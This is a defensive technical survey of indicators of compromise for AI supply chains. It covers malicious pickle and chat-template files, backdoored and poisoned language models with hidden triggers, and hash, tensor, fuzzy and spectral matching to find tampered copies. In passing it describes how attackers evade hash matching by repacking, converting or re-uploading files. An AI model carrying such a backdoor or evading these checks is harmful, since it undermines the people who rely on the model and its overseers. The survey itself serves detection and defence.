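# Indicators of compromise for AI models, datasets and machine-learning pipelines

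## Indicators of compromise and the parts of an AI supply chain

An indicator of compromise (IoC) is an observable, recorded sign that someone has attacked a computer system, or that a file or dataset is malicious. Examples include the fingerprint of a known virus and the internet address of a server that criminals use to control infected machines. Security teams collect these signs after an attack and share them with other organisations, which then search their own files and network logs for them or block them.

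Companies that run AI systems download models, datasets and supporting software made by others, and an attacker can tamper with any of these. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, carried malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Defenders would like indicators of compromise for these files that work as well as the ones they have for viruses. How close they can get depends on what makes the existing indicators useful and on how a model gets from its makers to its users.

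### How an ordinary indicator gets used

The usual reference is RFC 9424, *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards. The document counts any observable trace of an attacker, or of the attacker's methods, tools and infrastructure, as an IoC. Its examples include IP addresses and domain names in network traffic, hashes of malicious programs, and attack techniques that leave a recognisable mark in system logs.

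A hash here means an exact hash. A function such as SHA-256 reads a whole file of any size and returns a fixed-length value (64 hexadecimal digits) that is, for practical purposes, unique to that file. Two people can check that they have the same ten-gigabyte file by comparing their hashes.

When an employee opens a malicious email attachment, an analyst may examine the laptop and extract the attachment's hash and the address of the server that the malware contacted. Finding the address can be quick if the attacker wrote it into the malware, or slow if the malware keeps computing new addresses and the analyst has to reverse-engineer the computation. Paine and colleagues write, "An IoC without context is not much use for network defence," so the analyst then assesses the finding and notes which attack it belongs to, when it last appeared and how long it will probably stay useful.

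Defenders then share the indicators, by email or blog post if there are only a few, or in bulk through a standard machine-readable format such as STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). Recipients load them into tools that can act on them, such as a firewall, antivirus software or the server that looks up domain names for the company. When an indicator matches, the tool logs the event, raises an alert or blocks the connection, depending on how far the recipient trusts the indicator. A match does not prove a compromise, because a listed server may be a legitimate machine that attackers hijacked and that still does its normal job. When the attacker eventually moves on, the defender should delete the indicator, because the old address may now belong to somebody harmless.

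The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a service of this kind, Protective DNS, which refuses to look up known malicious domains for more than 925 public bodies. In 2021 it blocked over 160 million of 602 billion lookups, about one in 3,800, and each new entry on its list protected every subscriber at once. Short lists can be worth sharing too. British investigators and their industry partners circulated 9 hashes and email subject lines, 5 IP addresses and 7 domain names to defend against APT33, a hacking group that industry analysts consider state-sponsored. Paine and colleagues call such indicators an effective tool against the group, but they don't report how many attacks the list stopped.

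### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group. The security analyst David Bianco noticed that people mostly talked about the report's appendix of domain names and hardly ever about the appendix describing how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. He responded with *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a diagram that ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have once defenders can detect and block those indicators.

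| Level, from the base up | Example | What the attacker must do to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The hash of one malicious program | Change any byte of the file |
| IP addresses | The address of a control server | Switch to another server or an anonymising proxy |
| Domain names | A domain that the malware contacts | Register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to become visible everywhere |
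| Network and host traces | A misspelt browser name in web requests; a file that the malware always leaves behind | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
| Tools | A password cracker that defenders recognise in all its variants | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Stealing stored login credentials and reusing them on other machines | Learn a new way of working |

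The indicators that are easiest for defenders to collect and share are also the easiest for attackers to change. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from the company where Bianco later worked, uses the pyramid to rank indicators both by how hard they are to collect and apply and by how much their loss sets the attacker back. Anyone can compute a hash with a standard command and paste it into an email, and nobody needs training to interpret a match, but the attacker can evade it by adding a null byte to the end of the file. A description of how a group steals credentials will remain useful when the group switches to new files, new servers and probably new tools, but someone has to study the intrusions closely to write it, and spotting the behaviour in logs takes a skilled analyst.

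Counts from AlienVault, an open platform for sharing indicators, mostly fit the pyramid. According to Paine and colleagues, in January 2023 it held about 5.5 million SHA-256 hashes, some 27,000 malware families and 631 attack groups. It also held nearly 65 million domain names, far more than expected from the pyramid's shape. One likely reason is that some malware generates domain names by algorithm. The Android malware Flubot, for example, produced 25,000 candidates a month.

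More durable indicators tend to produce more false alarms. A good hash almost never matches the wrong file. A suspicious browser name in a web request may match legitimate software that uses the same code library, and the broad behavioural descriptions at the top of the pyramid are even more prone to false matches. Paine and colleagues therefore recommend collecting indicators at every level and combining the weaker ones, since two vague signs that appear together can be fairly convincing. They also concede that nobody has worked out exactly how the burden on the attacker, the indicator's fragility and its precision trade off against each other. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the research organisation MITRE, has since released a method for building robust detections that draws on Bianco's idea. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes the method.

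Bianco put hashes at the bottom of the pyramid and wrote that they change so easily that in many cases defenders may not want to track them at all. Paine and colleagues disagree in their RFC. Attackers often leave a file unchanged even though they could change it in seconds, so a defender who ignores the known hash misses an easy chance to stop them. Many attackers also reuse the same off-the-shelf program, and one hash catches them all. Paine and colleagues rely largely on their own experience rather than on any measured comparison, but their position seems the better one, since checking another hash takes almost no computation. Bianco did rank one kind of hash higher, alongside tools. A fuzzy hash, or similarity digest, gives similar values to similar files, so a small edit doesn't defeat it.

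### One model, from web page to user

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies in several other countries helped to release, divides an AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Olmo 3 is a convenient example of these parts because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes nearly every file it makes while building a model, whereas most developers of downloadable models release only the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built the whole family, including Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds).

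The chain starts with text that other people wrote, most of it from web crawls, plus a large collection of academic PDFs. The owners of those pages can edit them at any time. No version number changes when they do, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, so the next crawl picks up the edit without any warning. Ai2 controls the steps after that. It cleaned and deduplicated the text into a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then drew from the pool a training mix of about 6 trillion, called Dolma 3 Mix, in which some documents may appear more than once. The pool and the mix are the first artifacts in the chain. An artifact is any file or bundle that one step produces and another uses.

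Ai2 then trained a base model in three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and 50 billion tokens of long documents. Each stage ends in a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights. Ai2 controls the checkpoints, but the software that produces such files comes from many developers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects pulled in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

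Repeating the training cannot confirm that a checkpoint was produced as its makers claim. Producing the larger Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at market rates. Even someone who paid that would get different weights, because small variations in the order and rounding of calculations compound over millions of training steps. A checkpoint's hash therefore identifies the file but does not show how its makers produced it.

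The base model only continues text, so Ai2 trained it further on three smaller datasets. The first holds example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), the second holds pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and the third holds tasks whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning). Ai2 published a checkpoint after each round. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that uses these models, lists four in order: the base, the SFT version, the DPO version and the final Instruct model. Anyone can download and build on any of them, so tampering with an early one could affect models trained outside Ai2.

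Ai2 uploads all this to the Hugging Face Hub, a model hub (a public site that hosts models and datasets for download). In August, Ai2 (2026) announced an agreement that roughly tripled the Hub's storage for Ai2's work to nearly two petabytes. Hugging Face runs the servers, while whoever holds the credentials to Ai2's account decides which files appear under Ai2's name.

A model's page on a hub, called its repository, usually holds several kinds of file, of which the weights are by far the largest. The two most important formats for weights are pickle and safetensors. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and for years it was the normal way to save a model, but loading a pickle file can run code that someone has put inside it. Hugging Face designed safetensors as a replacement that stores only tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) and a short header. According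 to the format's documentation on docs.rs, the file starts with eight bytes that give the header's length, followed by the header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and then the raw numbers. Nothing in the file runs on loading. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that the loader rejects headers over 100 MB, so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's memory. An outside audit, summarised in EleutherAI's *Audit show that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

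A model's weights come with configuration files, short text files that record the model's dimensions and settings so that the loading software can build a network of the right shape. Other files hold the vocabulary of the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A chat model also comes with a chat template, which Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* defines as a template in the Jinja language that turns a list of messages into the single sequence the model reads. Templates can contain conditions and can add text that the user never typed. For example, the template for Alibaba's Qwen-3, reproduced in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, inserts an empty reasoning block when the user has switched reasoning off. A patient reader can work out what a template does, but Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its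 weights.

Users who download a model can choose which version they get. Requesting a repository by name fetches its current main version, which the publisher can replace at any time. *Answering in the User's Variety* records the snapshot hash of each main version it fetched in September and October 2026, so a reader can retrieve the same files even if Ai2 updates the repositories.

Many people then want a version of the model that runs well on a laptop, and a stranger may do the conversion. Converting a model usually involves quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the file smaller and faster to run. The common target is GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, a file consists of a header, a list of metadata entries, a list of tensors and then the weights themselves. The metadata includes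 the chat template, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* notes, so whoever converts the model can also change the template. The same person fills in the entry that names who quantised the model. The converted file usually keeps the original model's name, but even an honest conversion changes the weights slightly and the hash completely.

Last, an operator loads the file into serving software such as vLLM and makes it available to users. The software is normally packaged in a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The operator controls the settings, the output filters, and the rules that decide which model version answers each request. Changing those rules can switch users to another model while every file stays the same. The operator rarely controls the whole container, because its base often comes from a supplier such as NVIDIA. When the supplier updates the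 base, every image built on it inherits the change at its next rebuild.

Customers who use a model through a provider's API hold none of these files. The provider can replace the checkpoint without telling them, and they may notice that the answers have changed but have no file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no earlier version for customers to return to.

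## What counts as an indicator for an AI artifact

Even someone who has every file of a model needs to know which features of those files would be signs of an attack. Researchers at the telecoms group Orange and at the network equipment and security software company Cisco have each proposed an answer. Both proposals are specific about malicious code but vague about weights and training data.

### The Orange review

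In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the state of threat intelligence on attacks against AI. They asked how it differs from ordinary threat intelligence, which sources could feed a knowledge base and how reliable those sources are, how the knowledge base would help security tools, and how to measure the similarity between a recorded indicator and a newly found artifact.

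They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for six phrases, such as "AI incidents" and "AI vulnerabilities", followed the references in the papers they found, and organised what they extracted into a review. Their account of the method omits the number of papers and the rules for excluding papers. None of the six phrases mentions backdoors, poisoning or malicious models, so the search could easily have missed research on detecting tampered models that doesn't use threat-intelligence terms.

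Krawczyk and colleagues define indicators of compromise as evidence that a system or dataset might be compromised or malicious. They argue that hashes and IP addresses carry over from ordinary security, but that AI also needs its own indicators, such as suspicious model weights, unusual dataset patterns and modified training scripts. They don't explain what would make weights suspicious or a pattern unusual. A modified training script is the easiest of these to check, because a defender can compare it with the publisher's copy. But researchers often modify training scripts, so a difference alone is weak evidence of compromise.

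All the indicators they print are of familiar kinds. They list four hashes of malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories, the repositories' names and one IP address, all from an investigation by the security firm ReversingLabs. They also reproduce a table from another firm, NSFOCUS, with four IP addresses that analysts looked up while examining nine malicious models from a single Hugging Face user. Two of these addresses, which belonged to a research network in Sri Lanka and a research institute in South Korea, had no attacks on record. The other two had last appeared in attacks in 2019 and 2022. Addresses like these could belong to hijacked machines, or perhaps to a security experiment, and they are weak evidence without the model files that point to them.

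The sources that Krawczyk and colleagues examined fall into three groups: collections of weaknesses such as AVID, records of incidents, and catalogues of attackers' techniques such as MITRE ATLAS. They rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable. The incident database covered 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it records harm of every sort, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Its core fields include the date, the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed, but none is meant for a file hash, so the entries give defenders very little to search for. Krawczyk and colleagues found only a few documented cases of malicious model files, with very limited coverage.

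They leave AI-specific indicators to future work. They think researchers still have to establish which signs show that someone has tampered with a model, then design indicators based on them and test those in practice. They suggest unusual outputs, poisoned training data and suspicious updates as possible signs.

### Cisco's threats and evidence codes

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, start from the attacks. They list 22 types of supply-chain threat in four groups:

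- Seven concern what an attacker can hide in model files, tokenizers, archives and metadata, such as code that runs on loading or a malicious template.
- Five concern changes to training data, labels, weights, saved snapshots, or adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a base model).
- Five concern distribution, including malicious packages, compromised mirrors, lookalike names and tampered build systems.
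- Five concern what happens at run time, such as unauthorised network access or tampering with logs.

The last group has six entries, so the total may be 23. The groups also overlap, since code that runs when a model is loaded appears in the first group as a flaw in the file and in the last group as an effect.

Chang and colleagues write that every threat in the list points to the relevant file types, indicators, severity and mitigation, though the same report lists identifying known indicators as future work. *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026), a conference presentation, gives more detail, with tables that match attack techniques to file formats and to 24 numbered codes. Each code stands for a kind of evidence and has a severity rating. A file that mixes versions of the pickle format is rated low. Several pickle objects joined in one file,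 which can get past some filters, are rated medium. An import of a module that can run system commands is rated high, and a malicious chat template is rated critical.

Chang lists seven codes for code execution across six kinds of model file, and a programmer could turn most of them into a search. Backdoors get one code for all formats, described as "Hidden triggers in models activating malicious actions on specific inputs". That only defines a backdoor and doesn't give a scanner anything to search for. The code for data poisoning has the same problem. Chang also lists one for suspicious code in a dataset's script, but that would catch a malicious program shipped with the data and miss the poisoned examples. Cisco had therefore named the threats to data and weights by February 2026 without saying how to recognise them.

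### Five criteria

An indicator for an AI artifact should be observable, distinguish bad artifacts from good ones, still work after easy changes to the artifact, be easy to check, and be safe to share. Most of these requirements come from Paine and colleagues' discussion of ordinary indicators, but models and datasets change what it takes to meet each one.

Paine and colleagues require that defenders can extract an indicator from the technology it belongs to and then recognise it again in a later case. For a model, this means that two people with the same file should get the same reading. A hash meets this requirement, but "suspicious weights" does not until somebody specifies a measurement and a threshold. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group hosted by the standards body OASIS, explains part of the difficulty in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0*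 (2025). Ordinary software keeps sensitive information in specific memory locations, while a neural network spreads what it has learned across its weights, so an analyst often cannot point to a specific location in the model.

Malicious models are hard to pick out because nearly all models are harmless. Chang puts the number of open-source models on Hugging Face at more than 1.9 million. Suppose that a check wrongly flags one harmless model in a thousand, and that the hub also holds a hundred malicious models, about as many as researchers reported in early 2024. Even if the check catches all hundred, it will also flag some 1,900 harmless models, so only about 5% of its alerts will be correct.

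Usually only the attacker has a reason to alter an ordinary malware file, but honest users constantly quantise, convert and retrain models. A malicious model's hash can therefore stop matching even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Saving only the tensors as safetensors removes code hidden in a pickle file, but a backdoor in the weights may well carry over into the new file.

The compute a check needs matters most to whoever checks models in bulk. In a blog post about Cerberus, its service for scanning models on Hugging Face, Cisco said the hub had grown by roughly 800,000 models in about nine months, or nearly 3,000 a day. A check that took one GPU-hour per model would keep about 120 GPUs busy around the clock. Hugging Face could afford that, but a small company checking its own downloads would do better with a check that only reads the file.

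Sharing a hash reveals nothing harmful, but sharing a trigger phrase lets anyone who reads it activate the backdoor in every copy still in use. A published sample of poisoned training data can contain private text or serve as a template for other attackers. Defenders can still share such indicators with a small group, but this protects fewer people.

### Five classes of indicator

Possible indicators for AI artifacts fall into five classes. An exact indicator is a hash. A structural indicator is a suspicious feature of how a file is built, and a similarity indicator is a fingerprint close to that of a known bad file. A behavioural indicator appears only when someone runs the model, and an infrastructure indicator is an account, repository, domain or address that an attacker uses. Neither the Orange review nor Cisco's framework measures how well the classes perform, so the scores below are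 judgements.

| Class | Example | Observable | Separates bad from good | Survives cheap changes | Affordable | Safe to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Hash of a known malicious weights file | High | High | Low | High | High |
| Structural | System command inside a pickle file | High | Medium to high | Medium | High | Medium |
| Similarity | Fingerprint close to that of a known bad model | High | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | High |
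| Behavioural | Fixed response to a trigger phrase | Low without the trigger | Uncertain | Medium to high | Low | Low |
| Infrastructure | Account that uploaded malicious models | High | Medium | Low to medium | High | Medium |

Exact indicators score well on everything except durability, but a hash covers only the file it was computed from. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a model's weights untouched, packages them with an altered wrapper and metadata, and uploads the bundle again. The weights file still has the same hash as the genuine one. According to the paper, existing protections such as signed releases and container attestation rarely cover templates or configuration files. A record that gives a hash therefore needs to name the file, and a defender has to check every file in the repository to clear a whole model.

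Unlike hashes, structural indicators can catch a malicious file that nobody has seen before. Their durability score is only medium because an attacker can often rewrite the suspicious part in a less obvious way. They also lose value once published, since attackers can read a precise rule and learn what to avoid.

Krawczyk and colleagues propose several similarity methods, mostly borrowed from malware analysis and image search. These are hard to apply to models because thousands of harmless ones may descend from the same base as a malicious one, and all of them will resemble it to some degree. Infrastructure indicators such as account names have a related weakness, because an attacker can open a new account in minutes or hijack a respected one, where most of the files will be harmless.

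Behavioural indicators have the worst scores, but they are the only class that directly measures what a model does. A good one could recognise a backdoored model after several rounds of conversion, when every hash has changed. It is much less certain that anyone can produce such indicators reliably, with few enough false alarms given the numbers above.

### Indicators, vulnerabilities, risk flags and anomalies

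Security tools often put four different kinds of finding in the same report. Cisco says its Cerberus tool checks for risks including code execution, unexpected network access, restrictive software licences and suppliers from "geopolitically sensitive regions", such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A company may have good reasons to refuse a model on any of these grounds, but a restrictive licence is not evidence that somebody attacked the file.

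An indicator is evidence of an attack. If a downloaded file matches one of the hashes that ReversingLabs recorded, the defender should block it, then check whether any machine has already loaded it and what that machine did next.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An example is a bug in a model-loading library that lets a crafted file run code, and the remedy is to update the library. Cisco blurs the distinction between a vulnerability and evidence of an attack. Its heading "Artifact and Format Vulnerabilities" covers things that an attacker deliberately embeds in a file, most of which would count as evidence of an attack.

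A risk flag marks something that makes an attack easier without suggesting that one has happened. A model in pickle format is one example, since many honest publishers still use it. Cisco's evidence codes draw the distinction well for Keras, a library for building neural networks, whose Lambda layers can hold arbitrary Python code. One code marks any model with a Lambda layer, which is a risk flag. Another marks a Lambda layer that uses operations such as file access or system commands, which is much closer to an indicator.

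An anomaly is an oddity that nobody has explained yet. The pickle file with mixed format versions is one, since a badly written tool could produce it. So is an unusual chat template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* investigates the templates inside GGUF files, starting with whether any look suspicious, but a hobbyist's clumsy edit might look as strange as an attack. To find anomalies as software runs, CoSAI recommends recording which programming interfaces a model's software normally calls during training and testing, then raising an alert if it later contacts the file system or the network unexpectedly. Someone still has to investigate the alert. If the cause is malicious, the investigator can extract an indicator from the case and share it.

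### Whether a backdoor is a sign of compromise

Paine and colleagues tie indicators to an attacker or the attacker's activities, and a backdoor trained into a model does not fit that description well. A company that downloads a backdoored model has not been broken into, and its logs look normal. The model's developer may have added the backdoor on purpose. One could reasonably call the backdoor a product defect and a test for it quality control.

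Ordinary malware raises the same issue, yet defenders readily accept the hash of a virus as an indicator even while the virus sits unopened on a memory stick, because the hash identifies a file that somebody built to do harm. The definition from Krawczyk and colleagues allows for this, since it covers malicious things as well as compromised ones. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) likewise treats a backdoor as a security incident, and defines it as hidden functionality that someone has implanted in a model.

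The objection is stronger when applied to intent. Models pick up shortcuts from untampered data, so a model may react strangely to a phrase even though nobody intended it. A strange response alone is therefore an anomaly. It becomes an indicator once other evidence connects it to an attacker, such as a batch of fine-tuning examples that pair the phrase with the response, or apparently unrelated models from one account that all react the same way.

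Finding the response is a bigger obstacle. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a programme to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Attackers choose rare triggers, and without the trigger the model behaves as expected, even during testing, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have a backdoored model and no indicator of it.

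Confirming a backdoor also tells investigators little about where it came from. Developers may unknowingly acquire a compromised model or dataset from a vendor or repository, and backdoors can persist after transfer learning, in which a developer retrains an existing model for a new task. A company that finds a backdoor in its own model may have inherited it from a base model it downloaded a year earlier. The record should name the affected model, describe the trigger and response, and leave open whether anyone broke into the company's network unless there is separate evidence of a break-in. The origin also affects the repair, because CoSAI's advice to switch to a safe earlier snapshot and retrain from a trusted baseline will fail if the baseline already contains the backdoor.

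## Matching known bad files and their modified copies

Once an investigator has one malicious model, the simplest way to find other copies is to compare exact hashes. If a file on a company's server has the same hash as one that researchers have already analyzed, it contains whatever they found in their copy, regardless of its name or who uploaded it. Investigators can check this without loading the model.

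A hash mismatch is weak evidence that a file is not a copy of a known bad one. Saving a model again with a newer library can put its tensors in a different order, which changes the hash. Splitting a 15 GB file into three parts replaces one hash with three new ones. Correcting a typo in the author field changes the hash as completely as replacing the model would. In all three cases the weights are unchanged and the model gives the same answers. Quantising changes the weights, but usually so little that the copy behaves much like the original.

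Exact hashes still find many copies, because many people re-upload models unchanged. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) hashed the model files in Hugging Face's public repositories. About 1.18 million of the 5.69 million files were exact duplicates, and a third of the repositories held at least one. A hub that has the hash of a bad file can therefore find every unchanged re-upload of it with almost no extra work.

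A record of a malicious model should give hashes for the parts as well as the whole. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint hashes in pairs, one for a PyTorch file and one for a pickle file from the same repository. A PyTorch file is normally an archive with a pickle inside, so a defender who has the inner hash can still recognise the pickle after an attacker repacks the archive. These hashes use SHA-1, but researchers built two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so new records should use SHA-256.

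### Commits, tensors and chunks

Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system that gives every saved version a commit identifier. This identifier is a hash of the contents of all the files, the author, the date, the commit message and the previous version. Investigators can use it to specify exactly which versions of a repository were malicious, which matters if an attacker hijacked a respected account for two days and the owner then restored the files. It doesn't help them find copies, because the same files committed to another repository get a different identifier.

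Tensor hashes are better at that. Safetensors and GGUF files both list their tensors and the position of each, so a program can read the raw numbers of one tensor at a time and hash them separately. The result for one model is a set of perhaps a few hundred hashes, which stay the same when someone reorders the file, splits it or edits its metadata. A common way to compare two such sets, A and B, is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of hashes they share by the number of distinct hashes in the two sets together:

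$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If someone changes only the chat template of a known malicious model with 300 tensors, the file hash changes but all 300 tensor hashes still match, so the Jaccard similarity J is 300/300 = 1. If someone fine-tunes 20 of the tensors, 280 hashes match and each model has 20 of its own. That makes 320 distinct hashes, so J is 280/320 = 0.875. If someone quantises every tensor, no hashes match and J is 0, although the quantised copy probably behaves more like the original than the fine-tuned one does.

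Converting a model without quantising it can also break matches. The usual converter to GGUF rearranges the rows of two matrices in every layer of Llama-type models, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing where a model came from. In a model with 32 layers this affects 64 tensors. If nothing else changed, J would be 236/364, or about 0.65, even though the converted model gives the same answers. A matching tool has to undo the rearrangement before it computes the hashes.

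A high overlap doesn't show that a model is malicious, because most of the shared tensors may come from an innocent base model. Suppose an attacker fine-tuned 20 tensors of Llama. The other 280 are Meta's, and an honest developer who fine-tuned the same 20 tensors would also have an overlap of 0.875. The investigator should therefore publish only the 20 hashes that don't occur in the base model. A match on any of those is strong evidence of copying, unless the tensor is tiny or all zeros, since such tensors may be identical in unrelated models.

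In practice, fine-tuning tends to change far more than 20 tensors. Wang and colleagues hashed a random sample of 1,742 language-model repositories in units of different sizes and measured how much of the data was redundant at each size.

| Unit | Distinct hashes | Average size | Redundant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 5,683 | 3.7 GB | 3.8% |
| Layer | 63,878 | 306 MB | 7.5% |
| Tensor | 452,109 | 42 MB | 11.1% |
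| Chunk | 221,818,920 | 85 kB | 12.1% |

All these repositories belonged to five model families, but tensor hashing found only 11.1% of the data to be redundant. This suggests that most fine-tuned models differ at least slightly from their base model in nearly every tensor. If so, a list of tensor hashes would no longer match a malicious model after one ordinary round of further training.

Chunk hashing cuts a file into small pieces at points that depend on the content, so inserting a few bytes moves only the nearby cuts. It does slightly better than tensor hashing, mainly on the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. When a developer adds tokens to the vocabulary, the tensor's hash changes, but most of its rows and chunks stay the same. However, chunk hashing produces far more hashes. At the average size above, a 15 GB model has about 176,000 chunks, whose SHA-256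 hashes take up 5.6 MB, while 300 tensor hashes fit in 10 kB. A storage system can handle that, but it is a lot to attach to a threat report about one model.

Defenders can partly solve the quantisation problem by quantising malicious models themselves. The same tool with the same settings should normally produce the same bytes, so whoever publishes the hashes of a malicious model could also make the popular 4-bit and 8-bit versions and list their hashes. This wouldn't catch a copy made with a different version of the tool, but it takes little effort.

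### Similarity digests

Security teams already use several similarity digests, or fuzzy hashes, on ordinary malware, which attackers often rebuild to get a fresh exact hash.

The best-known fuzzy hashing tool is ssdeep. *SIREN* (2025), a paper on recognising software on supercomputers, explains that ssdeep cuts a file at points determined by its content, hashes each piece and joins the short results into one string. To compare two files, it counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the count into a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical).

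Trend Micro's TLSH slides a five-byte window along the file, counts byte combinations from each window in 128 counters, and records which quartile each counter falls in. Its score measures the distance between two files, so 0 means they are almost identical and higher scores mean they are less alike. TLSH needs at least 50 bytes of input, according to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025).

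LZJD borrows from the compression method behind zip files. It collects the set S of distinct byte strings that the compressor would add to its dictionary as it reads a file, and computes the distance between two files as

$$\text{LZJD}(A,B) = 1 - J(S_A, S_B)$$

To save space it keeps only a fixed number of hashes from each set, usually about a thousand, and estimates J from those.

Deep hashing trains a neural network to turn an item's features into a short binary code, so that similar items get similar codes. The distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance, which is 2 for 110100 and 100101. Krawczyk and colleagues propose deep hashing for AI artifacts and suggest weights, architecture, tokenizers and dataset embeddings as the features. They don't say what training examples would define which models count as similar, and they run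 no experiments with deep hashing or any of the other digests.

All these scores need a threshold. To set one, a defender scores pairs of files already known to be either modified copies of each other or unrelated. If the two groups' scores don't overlap, any threshold between them will do. If they do overlap, a stricter threshold misses more copies and a looser one raises more false alarms. On a model hub, where almost every file is harmless, the threshold has to be strict.

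The choice of unrelated pairs used to test a threshold matters at least as much. A threshold tested only against models from other families may seem accurate but flag every legitimate fine-tune of the same base model. Even on program files, where researchers have had years to tune these methods, no single method is best at everything. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) compares learning-based methods on large public datasets and recommends combining several.

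Digests built for program files may do much worse on model weights. Programs contain long stretches of code and text that an edit leaves unchanged, but a fine-tuned model may differ from its base by a tiny amount almost everywhere. Tiny numerical changes can flip many bits. Wang and colleagues give the example of changing 1.000 to 1.001, which flips five bits.

The main part of an ssdeep digest has room for at most 64 pieces, so in a 15 GB model each piece would cover more than 200 MB. Changing one weight in each piece would change every piece's hash, and the modified copy would look unrelated to the original. TLSH could instead make unrelated models look alike, because it only counts byte combinations, and over billions of bytes the counts may reflect the number format more than the particular model. LZJD relies on repeated strings, and weights probably contain few long ones.

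These are predictions, because no published study appears to have tested TLSH, LZJD or deep hashing on known malicious model files. The digests should be safer to use on a repository's small text files, such as scripts and configuration files, which resemble the material they were designed for.

### Fingerprints computed from the weights

Researchers who want to know whether one company copied another's model have developed similarity measures specifically for weights. The simplest is the bit distance of Wang and colleagues, which lines up two models weight by weight and averages the number of bits that differ:

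$$D(w,\hat{w}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i,\hat{w}_i)$$

Here n is the number of weights and H is the Hamming distance between the binary forms of two weights. With a threshold of 4 bits, the measure was right in 93.5% of cases about whether two models belonged to the same family. The threshold is a compromise, because related models were between 3.5 and 6 bits apart in Wang and colleagues' simulations, while the separate families Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are only about 4 bits apart. Both models also need the same shape and number format, so the measure can't compare a model with its quantised copy.

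Other methods boil each layer down to a few statistics that survive quantisation. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, take one matrix from each layer and compute its largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They divide each value by the total to get shares p and then calculate

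$$f = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The result is roughly the number of directions that matter. If 128 singular values are all equal, f is 128, and if one is much larger than the rest, f is close to 1. He and colleagues average f over eight groups of layers, from the first to the last, which gives eight numbers for each model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their two sets of numbers.

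This worked almost perfectly on 29 pairs of models, where fine-tuned relatives scored at least 0.973 and unrelated models at most 0.229. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 caught 27 of the 30 related pairs but flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. At that error rate, checking one known bad model against the 2.9 million repositories that Bin Adil and Aamir counted on Hugging Face in July 2026 would produce nearly 130,000 false matches. A correlation over eight numbers can easily be high by chance. The figures for the smaller set are also probably too optimistic, because He and colleagues chose eight groups by looking at the same 29 pairs. With 16 groups, the lowest score among the quantised, pruned and otherwise modified copies fell from 0.91 to 0.03.

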